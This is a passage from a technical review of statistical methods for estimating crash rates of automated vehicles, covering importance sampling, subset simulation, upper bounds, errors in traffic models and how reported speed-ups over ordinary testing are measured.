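With importance sampling, stopping once the confidence interval is narrow enough tends to produce estimates that are too low, because the interval shrinks fastest in runs that contain no large weight. Fixing the number of tests in advance avoids this, but nominal 95% intervals still contained the true value only 86 to 89% of the time in some experiments in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*. *Conservative Hypothesis Tests and Confidence Intervals using Importance Sampling* (2010) offers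 a correction for a related statistical problem. The corrected intervals kept their stated coverage without becoming excessively wide, while the coverage of the uncorrected ones could fall far short with few samples.

### Chains that stop exploring

Subset simulation has no importance weights to inspect, and its errors come from its Markov chains. It also failed on the two-variable problem, where Arief and colleagues found that its estimates were 30 to 40% too low.

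Suppose the limit-state function in the two-barrier example measures only the distance to the right-hand barrier, so it cannot detect a left-hand crash before it happens. The first 1,000 tests are ordinary ones and contain 1.35 left-hand crashes on average. In the 26% of runs where they contain none, every test kept for the next level is on the right, and the final estimate is about 0.00023. If they contain one, it starts a chain of ten, those ten become 100 at the next level, and the run stops with an estimate of about 0.0012. If they contain two, the estimate is about 0.0022.

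Independent runs would reveal the problem, because their estimates would fall into separate groups. The standard deviation of the estimates would be about 73% of their average, while Beck and Zuev's formula for well-tuned chains predicts about 32%. A larger first level helps, but a limit-state function that also includes the distance to the left-hand barrier removes the cause.

If left-hand crashes were a hundred times rarer, only about one run in 75 would contain one, and a dozen runs could easily agree on the wrong answer. Agreement between runs also can't rule out an error they all share, as the 36 consistent overestimates in the 2025 cut-in study showed.

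Testers tune the chains using the share of accepted steps, but this share doesn't measure movement between regions. A chain on the left may accept 40% of its steps and never cross to the right, so the balance between the two sides depends entirely on how many survivors started on each.

The tester can check this directly by counting ancestors. The tester labels each of the 100 tests that survive the first threshold, passes each label on to the tests that descend from it, and counts the different labels that remain among the final crashes. In the five-level run of the simplified cut-in, about 40 labels should remain if every step produced a nearly independent test. If the chains hardly moved, ten labels would remain after the second threshold and one after the third.

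When failures lie in separate regions, an estimate with few ancestors depends on a few chance draws. A low ancestor count doesn't prove an error, though, because a chain that moves far enough becomes independent of its starting point. Running more tests per level and tuning the steps better both raise the count.

### Settling for an upper bound

Since a missed region is invisible from inside a run, some researchers estimate a number that should lie above the true probability. The simplest bound comes from *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. It uses the cap on the weights from a defensive mixture. With 95% confidence,

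γ ≤ estimate + √(7.4·V/N) + 8.6·W/N

Here N is the number of tests, V is the sample variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. (The paper's theorem prints the last term inside the square root, but the proof has it outside, which is correct.)

In the defensive mixture above, W is 10 and N is 10,000, so the last term alone is 0.0086. Even in a run that misses every left-hand failure, the bound is about 0.009, which is above the true value of 0.00158.

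The last term also limits how tight the bound can be. With W = 10 the bound can never fall below 86/N, whereas an ordinary run with no failures gives a bound of 3/N. Lowering W to 2 helps, but the bound is then tighter than the ordinary Monte Carlo bound only once N is large enough for ordinary testing to have produced about 110 failures. In the paper's cruise-control example, the gap between the bound and the true value eventually shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for the ordinary bound. For very rare crashes, though, the bound protects against error but doesn't reduce the number of tests needed.

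Arief and colleagues get a bound from far fewer tests by assuming something about the shape of the failure region. They call the assumption orthogonal monotonicity: if a test fails, then any test that is at least as extreme in every input also fails. It follows that if a test is safe, every test that is milder in all inputs is safe too. Each safe test therefore vouches for a whole box of tests between itself and the origin. Their method works as follows:

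1. Run a first batch of tests, using any search method, and record which are safe.
2. Combine the boxes of all the safe tests. Treat everything outside them as a possible failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe tests from failures, then tighten its threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes.
4. Build a mixture proposal from the dominating points of the region that the network labels as failing, as in deep importance sampling.
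5. Estimate the probability of that region by importance sampling.

The region in step 5 contains every real failure, so its probability can't be lower than γ. The network does the labelling in this step, so no further simulations are needed. Sampling error remains, but the guarantee limits the chance that the result falls more than a chosen fraction below γ. Step 3 is there for efficiency. In the car-following problem, the jagged outline of the raw boxes had 5,644 dominating points, while the network's smoother region had 42. A poor network makes the bound looser but not invalid.

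The method needs a known input distribution with tails that are not too heavy and a formula simple enough for step 4. A normal distribution meets these conditions, but the Pareto distribution that Zhao and colleagues fitted to the reciprocal of the gap does not.

The tester must also know which direction is dangerous for each input, and intuition can be wrong. In a cut-in at a fixed time to collision, a smaller gap is less dangerous because the closing speed is lower, so the brakes can stop the car more easily. With 1.2 seconds to collision, the simulated car from the Ann Arbor study crashes from a gap of 24 metres but stops in time from 6 metres. A tester who set up the boxes assuming that smaller gaps are more dangerous could label real crashes as safe, and the bound would be worthless.

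Real driving software may have no direction in which tests consistently get harder to pass. In a 2025 critique of driving tests, Li and colleagues call an autopilot rational if passing a critical test implies passing the less critical ones, which is close to what orthogonal monotonicity requires. Five of the eight open autopilots they tested were not rational. Arief and colleagues support the monotonicity assumption for their own car-following problem with plots that vary two inputs at a time, chosen from five of the 15, and hold the others constant. Their problem also uses a simple textbook driver model.

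The bound also gets looser as the number of inputs grows. If the safe region is a box and a safe test reaches 90% of the way along each side, the test shows that 73% of the region is safe with three inputs but only 21% with 15. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* reports that the bound becomes conservative very quickly for this reason. The paper's iterative version of the method collects the first batch in stages, each near the dominating points found so far, and gives a much tighter bound. The paper also argues that upper bounds are little help in choosing between two prototypes with similar crash rates, because the safer car may have the looser bound.

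### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An estimate can be precise and complete and still answer the wrong question. Li and colleagues support their complaint about unavoidable crashes with counts from several studies of test generators:

| Source of the crashes | Crashes examined | Attributed to other vehicles, or not to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 151 (79%) |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 10 (32%) |
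| Random starting positions, constant speeds | 1,109 | 1,109 (100%) |
| CARLA Leaderboard, random starting positions | 104 | 25 (24%) |

These counts show who was to blame for each crash, not whether it could have been avoided. In Waymo's reconstructions, the software avoided 82% of the fatal crashes that the other driver started. A better driver might therefore have avoided some of the 151 AV-Fuzzer crashes, even though another vehicle caused them.

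Importance sampling handles unfair crashes well because its weights count them only as often as real traffic produces them. Subset simulation does the same through its level probabilities. Tools such as AV-Fuzzer make no such correction. Li and colleagues list using traffic that follows the real-world distribution as one way to keep tests fair.

Even with correct weights, the estimated crash rate doesn't separate crashes the software could have avoided from those it couldn't. Suppose a car crashes in 10 of every million cut-ins and 8 of those crashes are unavoidable. A new release that halves the avoidable crashes lowers the rate only from 10 to 9 per million, and estimates with a relative half-width of 20% can't reliably detect a 10% drop.

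The tester can solve this by adding up the weights of avoidable and unavoidable crashes separately. For cut-ins, the time to collision can be used to separate the two. At a closing speed of 20 metres per second, a car that braked instantly at 10 metres per second squared would need a time to collision of 1.0 seconds to avoid a crash. The simulated Ann Arbor car needs 1.3 seconds because its brakes take time to build up. A crash below 1.0 seconds is therefore unavoidable by braking, one between 1.0 and 1.3 seconds is due to the brake delay, and one above 1.3 seconds suggests a software fault. Each sum needs its own ESS of about 41. Any comparison with human drivers should use the full rate, because human crash statistics include unavoidable crashes too.

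Whether a crash counts as avoidable also depends on when the test begins. The Ann Arbor cut-in starts when the other vehicle's centre line crosses the lane marking. A careful driver might have noticed the vehicle drifting a second before that and slowed down, or might not have been driving beside it at all. A crash that is unavoidable once the test starts may therefore have been easy to avoid earlier. No weighting can correct for this, because the test leaves out the part of the drive in which the software could have acted.

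## What each method must know beforehand, and what errors in it do

Importance sampling and subset simulation estimate the crash rate under the traffic model, so errors in the model carry over to the estimate. If dangerous cut-ins are rarer in the model than in real traffic, both methods underestimate the crash rate. Agreement with ordinary Monte Carlo doesn't rule out such an error, as the 2016 lane-change study showed.

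### What the tester has to supply

| What the tester supplies | For importance sampling | For subset simulation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic model | A formula for its density at every test | A way to draw tests from it, and density ratios between neighbouring tests | Driving data, with judgement where data are missing |
| Events per mile | Yes, for a rate per mile | Yes, for a rate per mile | Driving data |
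| Failure rule | Yes | Yes | Judgement, plus crash records for injury curves |
| Family of proposals | One that can reach every common kind of failure | None | Judgement |
| Limit-state function | Only if the search works in stages | One that ranks near misses correctly | Judgement and the physics of braking |
| Failures to start from | At least one in each search round, unless the search works in stages | None | Trial runs in the simulator |
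| Recorded crashes | None | None | Crash records |

Neither method needs a recorded crash to start its search, because the failures come from simulating the car. Crash records help only in choosing scenarios beforehand and checking the result afterward.

Many methods also assume that the inputs are independent and normally distributed. According to *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (2026), a tester who knows the joint distribution explicitly can convert it exactly to this form. A tester who knows only each input's own distribution and the correlations can use an approximation called the Nataf distribution. It links the inputs as a joint normal distribution would, so two inputs rarely take extreme values together unless they are strongly correlated. If small gaps and high closing speeds coincide more often in real traffic than the approximation implies, the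 estimated crash rate will be too low.

### How errors in the traffic model grow

In the simplified cut-in, the danger X has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the car crashes above 10. Suppose the tester uses that model, but real traffic follows one of the other two rows:

| Real traffic | Cut-ins with X above 1 | Cut-ins with X above 3 | Crashes per 100,000 cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 37% | 5.0% | 4.5 |
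| Exponential, mean 1.1 | 40% | 6.5% | 11.3 |
| Pareto, shape 0.1, mean 1 | 35% | 5.6% | 57 |

Raising the mean by 10% multiplies the crash probability by 2.5. The Pareto tail multiplies it by 12.5, although the mean is unchanged and ordinary cut-ins look almost the same. In all three cases the tester would report 4.5 per 100,000, with a narrow confidence interval.

Recording more cut-ins reduces the error in the mean. With n recorded cut-ins, the average has a relative standard deviation of 1/√n, and a small relative error in the average produces a relative error ten times as large in the crash probability. Estimating the crash probability to the usual precision (20% at 80% confidence) therefore takes 41 × 10², or about 4,100, recorded cut-ins. This factor of ten grows as crashes get rarer, and would be 16 for a crash probability of one in ten million.

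More data doesn't remove the Pareto error if the tester keeps fitting an exponential distribution. The fitted mean converges to 1 and the estimate to 4.5, while the true value is 57. The tester has to estimate the shape of the tail from the data as well, which takes about 70,000 cut-ins for the same precision. Fitting the tail to only the most dangerous 5% of events raises that to about 290,000. Even then, the fitted formula has to remain accurate out to the crashes.

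### The exponential fit in the 2016 lane-change study

Zhao and colleagues modeled the reciprocal of time to collision with an exponential distribution rather than a Pareto because the exponential is simpler and the two differed by only 0.23% in their scores on the Bayesian information criterion.

A percentage is the wrong way to compare these scores. The criterion is

BIC = p · ln n − 2 · ln(likelihood)

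where p is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of events. Only the absolute difference between two scores matters, and by the usual convention a difference above 10 is very strong evidence for the lower score. The percentage even depends on the units. Recording time to collision in minutes instead of seconds adds the same amount to both scores, which changes the percentage and leaves the difference alone.

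The absolute difference in Ann Arbor was probably above 1,000. If the average reciprocal time to collision there was close to the 0.065 per second that Xu and colleagues found in Shanghai, the exponential's score for the 173,692 events would be about 600,000 in size, and 0.23% of that is about 1,400.

A gap that large almost certainly favours the Pareto distribution. The exponential is a Pareto distribution with shape zero, so the best Pareto fit has at least as high a likelihood, and the criterion's penalty is only about 12 points for each extra parameter. In the simplified cut-in, a gap of 1,400 points would correspond to a shape of about 0.09, which raises the crash probability tenfold.

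The gap in the scores shows that the exponential is the wrong shape somewhere, but not whether the 2016 crash rate is too high or too low, let alone that it is ten times too low. The Pareto may have scored better because it fits ordinary cut-ins better, and the later piecewise model, with its separately fitted tail, gave a crash probability nine times lower.

### A check against crash records

In the 2016 study, ordinary testing needed 47.1 million miles to reach the usual precision, which takes about 41 crashes, so the simulated car had one cut-in crash per 1.1 million miles. For real driving, the same paper cites 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the US over 2.99 trillion miles, or one crash per 5 to 12 million miles. Each of these crashes normally involves one car that changes lanes and one that it cuts in on, so this is the right rate to compare with that of the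 simulated car, which others cut in on.

Two other models built from the Ann Arbor recordings can be checked the same way. In the cut-in part of their 2019 study, Feng and colleagues sorted 414,770 cut-ins into cells 2 metres wide in gap and 0.4 metres per second wide in closing speed, and drew tests from the resulting histogram instead of a fitted curve. With the simulated car from the 2016 study, ordinary testing took 96,300 tests to reach a relative half-width of 30%.

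| Source | Miles per crash |
|---|---|
| Single exponential (2016) | 1.1 million |
| Piecewise model | about 10 million |
| Histogram (2019), counting a gap under 1 metre as an accident | about 7,000 |
| Reported lane-change crashes in the US | 5 to 12 million |

The histogram result is too high to be an ordinary crash rate. It implies about 180 accidents among the recorded cut-ins, while human drivers would have had less than one reported lane-change crash over the same distance. The 1-metre rule probably explains much of this gap, since it counts very close cut-ins as accidents. A histogram also gives faulty distance readings the same weight as real events and assigns zero probability to any unrecorded combination.

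The 2016 estimate is 4 to 11 times the human rate, partly because the simulation counts bumps at walking pace as crashes and people often don't report those. If half of lane-change crashes go unreported, the share Zhao assumed for rear-end crashes, the ratio falls to between 2 and 5. A tester could make the comparison fairer by counting only simulated crashes above some impact speed.

The simulation also leaves out some ways that real drivers avoid crashes. The other vehicle holds its speed after crossing the lane marking, whereas a real driver may speed up or swerve back. A real driver who is cut in on may have slowed down before the other vehicle crossed the line, or may steer away. The simulated car can only brake, and its emergency brake is a reconstruction of the production one. The remaining possible explanation for the gap is an error in the tail of the traffic model, and the piecewise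 result suggests that this error could account for all of it.

The US figures, however, include sideswipes, which the simulation leaves out, so a like-for-like comparison would show a larger gap.

The best way to tell these explanations apart is to run a model of a human driver through the same simulated cut-ins. If the simulated human crashes far more often than real people do, the traffic or the driver model is wrong. A high crash rate for the automated car is more believable if the simulated human's rate matches that of real people.

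### Calibrating simulated drivers to real crash rates

Crash records can also go into the traffic model itself. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* starts from car-following and lane-changing models that reproduce normal driving but were designed for crash-free traffic. To produce crashes, the researchers give each simulated vehicle a small probability, at each time step, of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while.

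They then adjust the probability of each type of human error until the simulated crashes match real ones:

1. Run the simulation and record how much each type of error contributes to each type of crash.
2. Assume that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes.
3. Find the multipliers that bring the simulated crash frequencies closest to the real ones, keeping each multiplier between 0.5 and 2.
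4. Run the simulation again and repeat, because the assumption in step 2 holds only for small changes.

The real frequencies come from Michigan crash records for 2016 to 2021.

This corrects the total number of crashes and the mix of types. Because the researchers tuned the model to match the crash data, the match isn't independent evidence that the model is right. Drivers who look away for three seconds and drivers who misjudge a gap can cause the same number of rear-end crashes with other human drivers, yet pose very different hazards to an automated car that brakes within half a second. The target must also include unreported crashes, or the simulated drivers will be too careful.

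Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, tried to get realistic crash rates without any such correction. They trained a neural network to predict a vehicle's next acceleration and how uncertain that prediction is. They then looked at how far real drivers departed from the prediction, measured in predicted standard deviations. Normal distributions made departures of more than five standard deviations about 70,000 times too rare on average. A heavy-tailed formula with two parameters, a and k, came much closer:

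P(departure larger than s) = (1 + s/a)^(1/k), with k below zero

In their simulator, drivers with normally distributed departures had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where real drivers would have had about 70. This is strong evidence against the normal distribution, which the Ann Arbor car-following model also uses. The evidence for the heavy-tailed formula is weaker. It gave 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of 2, but the published test statistic implies only about four simulated crashes, so the formula's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 8. The real rate is also close to the US average for all roads, while the simulated drivers were based on recordings of German motorways.

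### Why heavy tails need more data

Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, explain why the shape of the tail matters when many random inputs add up, as they do in car-following. They study the probability that a sum of independent inputs exceeds a high threshold. If the inputs have light tails, as normal ones do, the sum usually exceeds the threshold because every input is a little higher than usual, so data on fairly ordinary values are enough. If the tails are heavy, the sum usually exceeds it because one input is enormous, and estimating how often that happens requires data from the far tail.

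One test used recorded values directly as the input distribution, with ten inputs and a true probability of about 1 in 100,000. For light-tailed inputs, a thousand recorded values gave usable estimates. For heavy-tailed inputs, 100,000 values still gave estimates far below the true probability, and a million were barely enough. Rough formulas for the number of values needed give similar results, with about 330 for exponential inputs and more than a million for heavy-tailed ones.

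Cutting off the top 0.1% of the input distribution removed almost all of the failure probability in the heaviest-tailed cases. The fitting method for the Ann Arbor car-following model did something similar by smoothing the accelerations and giving less weight to outliers.

Heavy tails would also undermine that study's proposal, which shifts each step by a small amount. If most real crashes follow a single violent stop, the proposal concentrates tests on the wrong manoeuvre.

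### Moving a traffic model to another place or time

Traffic models don't transfer well between places. Using the same selection rules, Xu and colleagues found one cut-in every 10 miles in Shanghai and one every 3 miles in Ann Arbor. The same simulated car came into conflict in about 0.4% of the Shanghai cut-ins and 0.7% of the closing cut-ins in Ann Arbor. The Shanghai conflict rate comes from recorded cut-ins and the Ann Arbor rate from a fitted model, so geography may not be the only cause of the difference. Using Ann Arbor's figures in Shanghai would overstate both how often cut-ins happen and how often they turn dangerous.

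Differences between countries may matter less than differences between roads. The parameters that Chen and colleagues fitted to six German motorway sites imply that the chance of a departure in acceleration larger than ten predicted standard deviations ranges from 0.05% to 0.8%, a factor of 17. For the Chinese motorway in their data, the chance is 0.17%, which is within the German range. A model fitted to one stretch of motorway may therefore be inaccurate for another.

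A tester who has kept the test results can move an importance sampling estimate to a new city without running new simulations. Changing the traffic model changes only f(x) in the likelihood ratio f(x)/g(x), so the tester can recompute the weights. In the simplified cut-in, one batch of about 550 tests, drawn from the exponential proposal with mean 11, is enough to estimate all three crash probabilities in the table above to the usual precision. The weights for the Pareto row have infinite variance, but only because of values of X above about 230, which the tests will practically never reach. Reweighting fails if the new city has dangerous situations that the old proposal rarely produced.

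*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) suggests re-estimating its model's parameters as new data arrive, because traffic density, vehicle performance and driving behaviour will change over the years. It also found that some parameters, such as the delay in noticing a hazard the car first overlooked, had a negligible effect compared with the failure rate of the driving policy. Testers can use such comparisons to decide which parameters to update first.

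An automated car can change the traffic around it. The rate of one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles comes from the gaps that human drivers in Ann Arbor left in front of them. A car that always keeps a two-second gap may leave more room and attract more cut-ins. If drivers also cut in closer because they expect an automated car to yield, the two effects multiply. In the simplified example, 20% more cut-ins and a 10% rise in their average danger would together triple the crash rate per mile.

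The solution is to record how people drive around the automated car itself. A company with a large driverless fleet has these recordings, but a company testing its first prototype doesn't.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the result

The traffic model is built from limited data, which adds uncertainty beyond sampling error. *A Case Study on Quantifying Reliability under Extreme Risk Constraints* (2024), which concerns space missions, warns that ignoring uncertainty in the input distributions can give misleading estimates when data are sparse. It uses a Bayesian approach, which carries a range of plausible parameter values through the simulation instead of a single best fit.

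In the simplified cut-in example, suppose a tester has recorded 292 cut-ins with an average danger of exactly 1. The best estimate is still 4.5 crashes per 100,000, but the true average danger could easily be 7% higher or lower. The 80% range for the crash probability is therefore about 2 to 10 per 100,000, even with unlimited simulations. With as many events as the Ann Arbor study had, the range narrows to about 3% either side of the estimate. Both ranges assume that the exponential shape is right.

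Another common method is the bootstrap. The tester draws a new data set at random from the recorded events, with replacement, then refits the model and recomputes the crash probability, and repeats this many times. Huang, Lam and Liu found that for heavy-tailed inputs this vastly understates the uncertainty, even when the number of recorded events approaches one divided by the target probability. A resampled data set can never contain an event more extreme than the worst one recorded. They therefore recommend collecting far more events than one divided by the target probability when the tail is heavy, and found that an estimate of the tail's shape is a good warning sign.

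Extreme value theory extrapolates to the missing events. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution, the same family as the Pareto above, to the events beyond a high threshold, and uses it to calculate how often more extreme ones occur. Huang, Lam and Liu found that adding such a tail to the bootstrap helped, but could also introduce bias, because real tails follow the Pareto form only approximately.

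Extreme value theory can also turn near misses directly into a crash rate, a use that Åsljung contrasts with subset simulation. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning* (2026) fits the distribution to the time to collision in near misses, with the sign reversed so that larger values mean more danger. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero, so the probability of reaching zero is the crash risk. The method needs no crash records. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues applied a related method to recordings from automated vehicles on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

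This offers another check on a traffic model. If the model is right, extrapolating from the near misses it generates for human drivers should give about the same crash rate as extrapolating from recorded ones. But the extrapolation is uncertain. In the simplified cut-in, 10,000 recorded events would include about 500 above X = 3, and extrapolating from these to X = 10 gives an 80% range of roughly 1.5 to 13 crashes per 100,000. Assuming an exponential shape would narrow the range to about 13% either side of the estimate, but most of that apparent precision comes from the assumption.

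A more cautious tester can calculate the worst case. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation* that standard methods assume the distribution is known exactly. Their method instead finds the highest failure probability among all distributions within a distance δ of the fitted one. The distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, shifting a standard normal distribution by a tenth of a standard deviation gives a distance of 0.1.

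They use a result that makes this calculation simple. The worst-case probability equals the probability, under the fitted model, of an enlarged failure region that includes every test within some distance u of a failure. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw one batch of tests that concentrates on the edge of the failure region.
2. Use the weighted results to find the u that corresponds to δ.
3. Use the same batch to estimate the probability of the enlarged region.

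The bound can be very pessimistic. If a test fails when a standard normal input exceeds 4, the failure probability is 3.2 in 100,000. With δ = 0.1, the worst case is 660 in 100,000, about 200 times higher, whereas shifting the whole distribution by 0.1 towards failure would raise the probability only 1.5-fold. The worst case is so much higher because the bound also covers distributions in which nearly all tests stay the same and the whole change allowed by δ goes into moving the most extreme ones into failure. Even with δ = 0.01, roughly the error in a mean estimated from 10,000 recordings, the worst case is 14 times the original estimate. The method also assumes that the inputs follow a normal or similar distribution and that the failure region is convex, so it doesn't apply when a car can hit a barrier on either side.

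*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous for a car. It counts every scenario equally instead of weighting each by its probability, so it needs no large set of driving data. The paper argues that, for highly automated cars, comparing two cars this way gives approximately the same result as comparing their crash rates.

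That can't hold for every pair of cars. In the simplified cut-in, suppose X ranges from 0 to 20. Car A crashes whenever X is above 10, or in half of all scenarios. Car B crashes only when X is between 2 and 3, or in 5% of them. Car B looks ten times safer by share of scenarios, but it crashes about 1,900 times as often in traffic, where mild cut-ins are far more common than severe ones.

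## What a reported speed-up measures

Papers on these methods usually state their main result as a speed-up over ordinary testing. Zhao and colleagues reported speed-ups for cut-ins in 2016 and, in a separate study, for car-following. In both studies, the ordinary and accelerated tests ran until the relative half-width of the 80% confidence interval fell to 20%.

| Event | Cut-ins (ratio of miles) | Car-following (ratio of tests) |
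|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 2,770 | 328 |
| Crash | 11,700 | 112,000 |
| Injury | 18,600 | 135,000 |

Both methods stop at the same precision, so the choice of precision cancels out of the ratio. But ordinary testing stops at about its 41st crash, and the number of tests this takes varies randomly by about 16% from run to run. A gap like the one between 112,000 and 135,000 may therefore be due to chance.

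The two columns can't be compared with each other, because one divides miles by miles and the other divides tests by tests.

### Taking the cut-in figures apart

For conflicts, ordinary testing took 5,900 simulated cut-ins and importance sampling took 364, or 16 times fewer. The rest of the 2,770-fold speed-up comes from how Zhao and colleagues count distance. For ordinary testing, they count 7.64 miles per cut-in, the average distance between closing cut-ins in Ann Arbor. For accelerated testing, they count only the distance the car covers during the simulated cut-in, which averages 72 metres. This difference multiplies the speed-up by about 170.

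Any simulation that starts at the cut-in, including ordinary Monte Carlo, saves this factor of 170. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the gain comes partly from modelling only the lane change.

For crashes, the accelerated tests covered 4,020 miles. At 72 metres each, that would be about 89,000 tests, a seventieth of the 6.2 million that ordinary testing needs. But crash tests are probably longer, because a conflict test ends when the gap falls to 9.1 metres. According to Zhao's thesis, there were 57,700 crash tests, so they averaged 112 metres and the sampling factor rises to 107. The injury row below assumes the same length.

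| Event | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Factor from sampling | Factor from skipping the miles between cut-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 5,900 | 364 | 16 | 170 |
| Crash | 6.2 million | 57,700 | 107 | 110 |
| Injury | 6.2 million | about 36,000 | 170 | 110 |

If the crashes are of similar severity, estimating the injury rate takes about as many ordinary tests as estimating the crash rate, although few crashes injure anyone. Each simulated crash adds its injury probability to the total, so the tester needs roughly 41 crashes rather than 41 injuries.

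The car-following speed-ups would be 6 to 18 times as large if they were also measured in miles, counting the miles skipped between qualifying stretches of car-following. The Ann Arbor recordings contain one such stretch every 8.1 miles, and a simulated test covers between 0.4 and 1.4 miles, depending on which of the two published durations is right.

### How rarity drives the number

Ordinary testing needs about 41/γ tests. If an accelerated method needs n tests for the same precision, then

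speed-up = 41 / (γ · n)

In the car-following study, Zhao and colleagues needed 3,260 accelerated tests for conflicts, 3,840 for crashes and 3,100 for injuries. Ordinary testing needed 1.07 million tests for conflicts and 430 million for crashes. Crashes were about 400 times rarer than conflicts, and their speed-up was about 340 times larger, although the number of accelerated tests was similar. Zhao and colleagues suggest that rarity is the likely reason for the difference. By the same logic, testing a car that crashed a tenth as often would give a nearly tenfold larger speed-up with the same method.

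Keeping n steady as failures get rarer is still an achievement, and the cut-in method didn't manage it. Crashes in that study were about 1,000 times rarer than conflicts, but estimating their rate took 160 times as many accelerated tests, so the sampling factor rose only from 16 to 107. The published crash figures, 11,700 for cut-in and 112,000 for car-following, make the car-following method look about ten times better. Its speed-up counted in tests is about 1,000 times larger, but much of that comes from rarer crashes. At the same precision, n is a fairer measure of a method.

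The 2019 case studies by Feng and colleagues show both influences. Besides cut-ins and car-following, they simulated a highway exit. The tested car must move one lane to the right and leave within 200 metres while two other vehicles are in the way, and it fails if it misses the exit.

| Scenario | Ordinary tests | Accelerated tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 96,300 | 51 | 1,888 |
| Highway exit | 660,000 | 2,600 | 255 |
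| Car-following | 18.75 million | 50 | 375,000 |

Feng and colleagues attribute the spread mainly to how much their substitute driver model differs from the tested car. That may explain the highway exit, which needed about 50 times as many accelerated tests as the others. It can't explain the 200-fold gap between cut-ins and car-following, which needed almost the same number of accelerated tests. That gap comes from the number of ordinary tests.

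### Costs that the figures leave out

The published number of tests, n, usually excludes those used to search for a proposal distribution. For conflicts in the cut-in study, the search took ten rounds of 100 tests. If each of the three speed bands had its own rounds, the search took 3,000 tests, and counting them reduces the saving over 5,900 ordinary tests from 16-fold to 1.8-fold. If 100 tests per round covered all three bands, the saving is about fourfold.

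The search for a proposal matters much less for rare events, because ordinary testing then takes millions of tests. A team can also reuse a proposal for the next software release if the new version fails in similar situations.

Tests can also differ in how long they take to run. In the 2026 study of a commercial truck, an ordinary run took about 47 seconds, while a run steered by adaptive stress testing took about 66. A ratio of test counts would therefore have overstated the speed-up in computer time by about 40%.

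On a test track, the absolute number of tests matters more than the speed-up ratio. In the 2021 Michigan highway study, the better of the two cars needed 23,200 accelerated tests of 400 metres each. That is about 5,800 miles of driving, 6,000 times less than ordinary testing but still a lot of track time. *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query* (2025) modifies the Michigan method to make its results more repeatable. According to the paper, the modified method takes about as much testing effort as existing track procedures for driver-assistance features, though its experiments were in simulation.

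### The baseline is another simulation

The 47.1 million miles that Zhao and colleagues compare their crash tests with come from ordinary Monte Carlo in the same traffic model, not from road driving, so the figure changes when the model does. With the piecewise model that Huang and colleagues fitted to the same recordings, ordinary testing would need 55 million tests, compared with 6.2 million in Zhao's model. A single exponential proposal then needed 12,320 tests, so the sampling factor is about 4,500 instead of 107, though the simulated cars in the two studies may also differ.

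Huang and colleagues calculated the 55 million from their own estimate of γ and did not run the tests. This is sensible when the estimate is right, but if it misses failures, the calculated speed-up is too large.

In the earlier example with two barriers, a proposal centred on the right-hand barrier reaches the usual precision after about 160 tests and gives γ = 0.00023. The tester would calculate a baseline of 177,000 tests from that value and report a speed-up of 1,100. The true baseline is 26,000 tests, and the proposal that correctly covers both barriers has a speed-up of about 110, a tenth of the figure reported for the wrong estimate.

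A baseline can also be needlessly slow. In the cut-in study by Feng and colleagues, ordinary testing drew 96,300 times from a histogram with only 3,420 cells. If the simulated car always reacts the same way to the same cut-in, running each cell once and weighting it by its frequency would give the exact answer in 3,420 tests. Compared with that baseline, using 51 tests is a 67-fold speed-up instead of a 1,888-fold one. This shortcut doesn't work for car-following, where there are far too many possible 30-second tests to run each one.

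Comparisons with real road testing are harder. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reviews ways to reduce validation effort, including driving on routes chosen because they are difficult. It identifies the lack of a way to quantify the saving as a shortcoming and proposes importance sampling as a possible remedy. To use it, a tester would need to know how much more often each kind of situation occurs on the chosen routes than in normal driving.

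### Why a complete driving stack showed only 2 to 20

O'Kelly and colleagues reported a speed-up of 2 to 20 for complete driving software, far smaller than 112,000, partly because failures were much more common in their tests. At their loosest threshold, about 1.9 runs in 1,000 counted as failures, so ordinary testing would need 22,000 runs to reach the usual precision. A method that needed 3,500 tests, as in car-following, would have shown a speed-up of 6.

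At the strictest threshold, only about one run in 80,000 failed, and a method that needed 3,500 tests would have shown a speed-up of over 900. Rarity therefore can't explain the result. The method was less efficient because the proposal could change the other drivers only within tight limits.

Because the figure is based on the number of dangerous events found, it is also only an upper limit on the reduction in the number of tests. A proposal that makes failures 20 times as common can reduce the number of tests by a factor of at most about 20, and it reaches that limit only if all the failures have equal weights. The measured ratio is also uncertain, because the 100,000 ordinary runs for the lidar car contained only two failures at the strictest threshold.

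The same paper gives a second speed-up, over real-world testing, of 10 to 300 times the number of processors, so a team could double it by renting twice as many computers. This figure also includes the simulator's own speed, which is up to 30 times real time on each processor.

### Speed-ups in newer work

*TeraSim* (2025) describes an open-source traffic simulator from the University of Michigan and reports a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times in estimating collision rates. For details, it refers readers to earlier papers, including the one on dense reinforcement learning. Those figures came from particular cars and roads, and they would be different for a car with a different crash rate.

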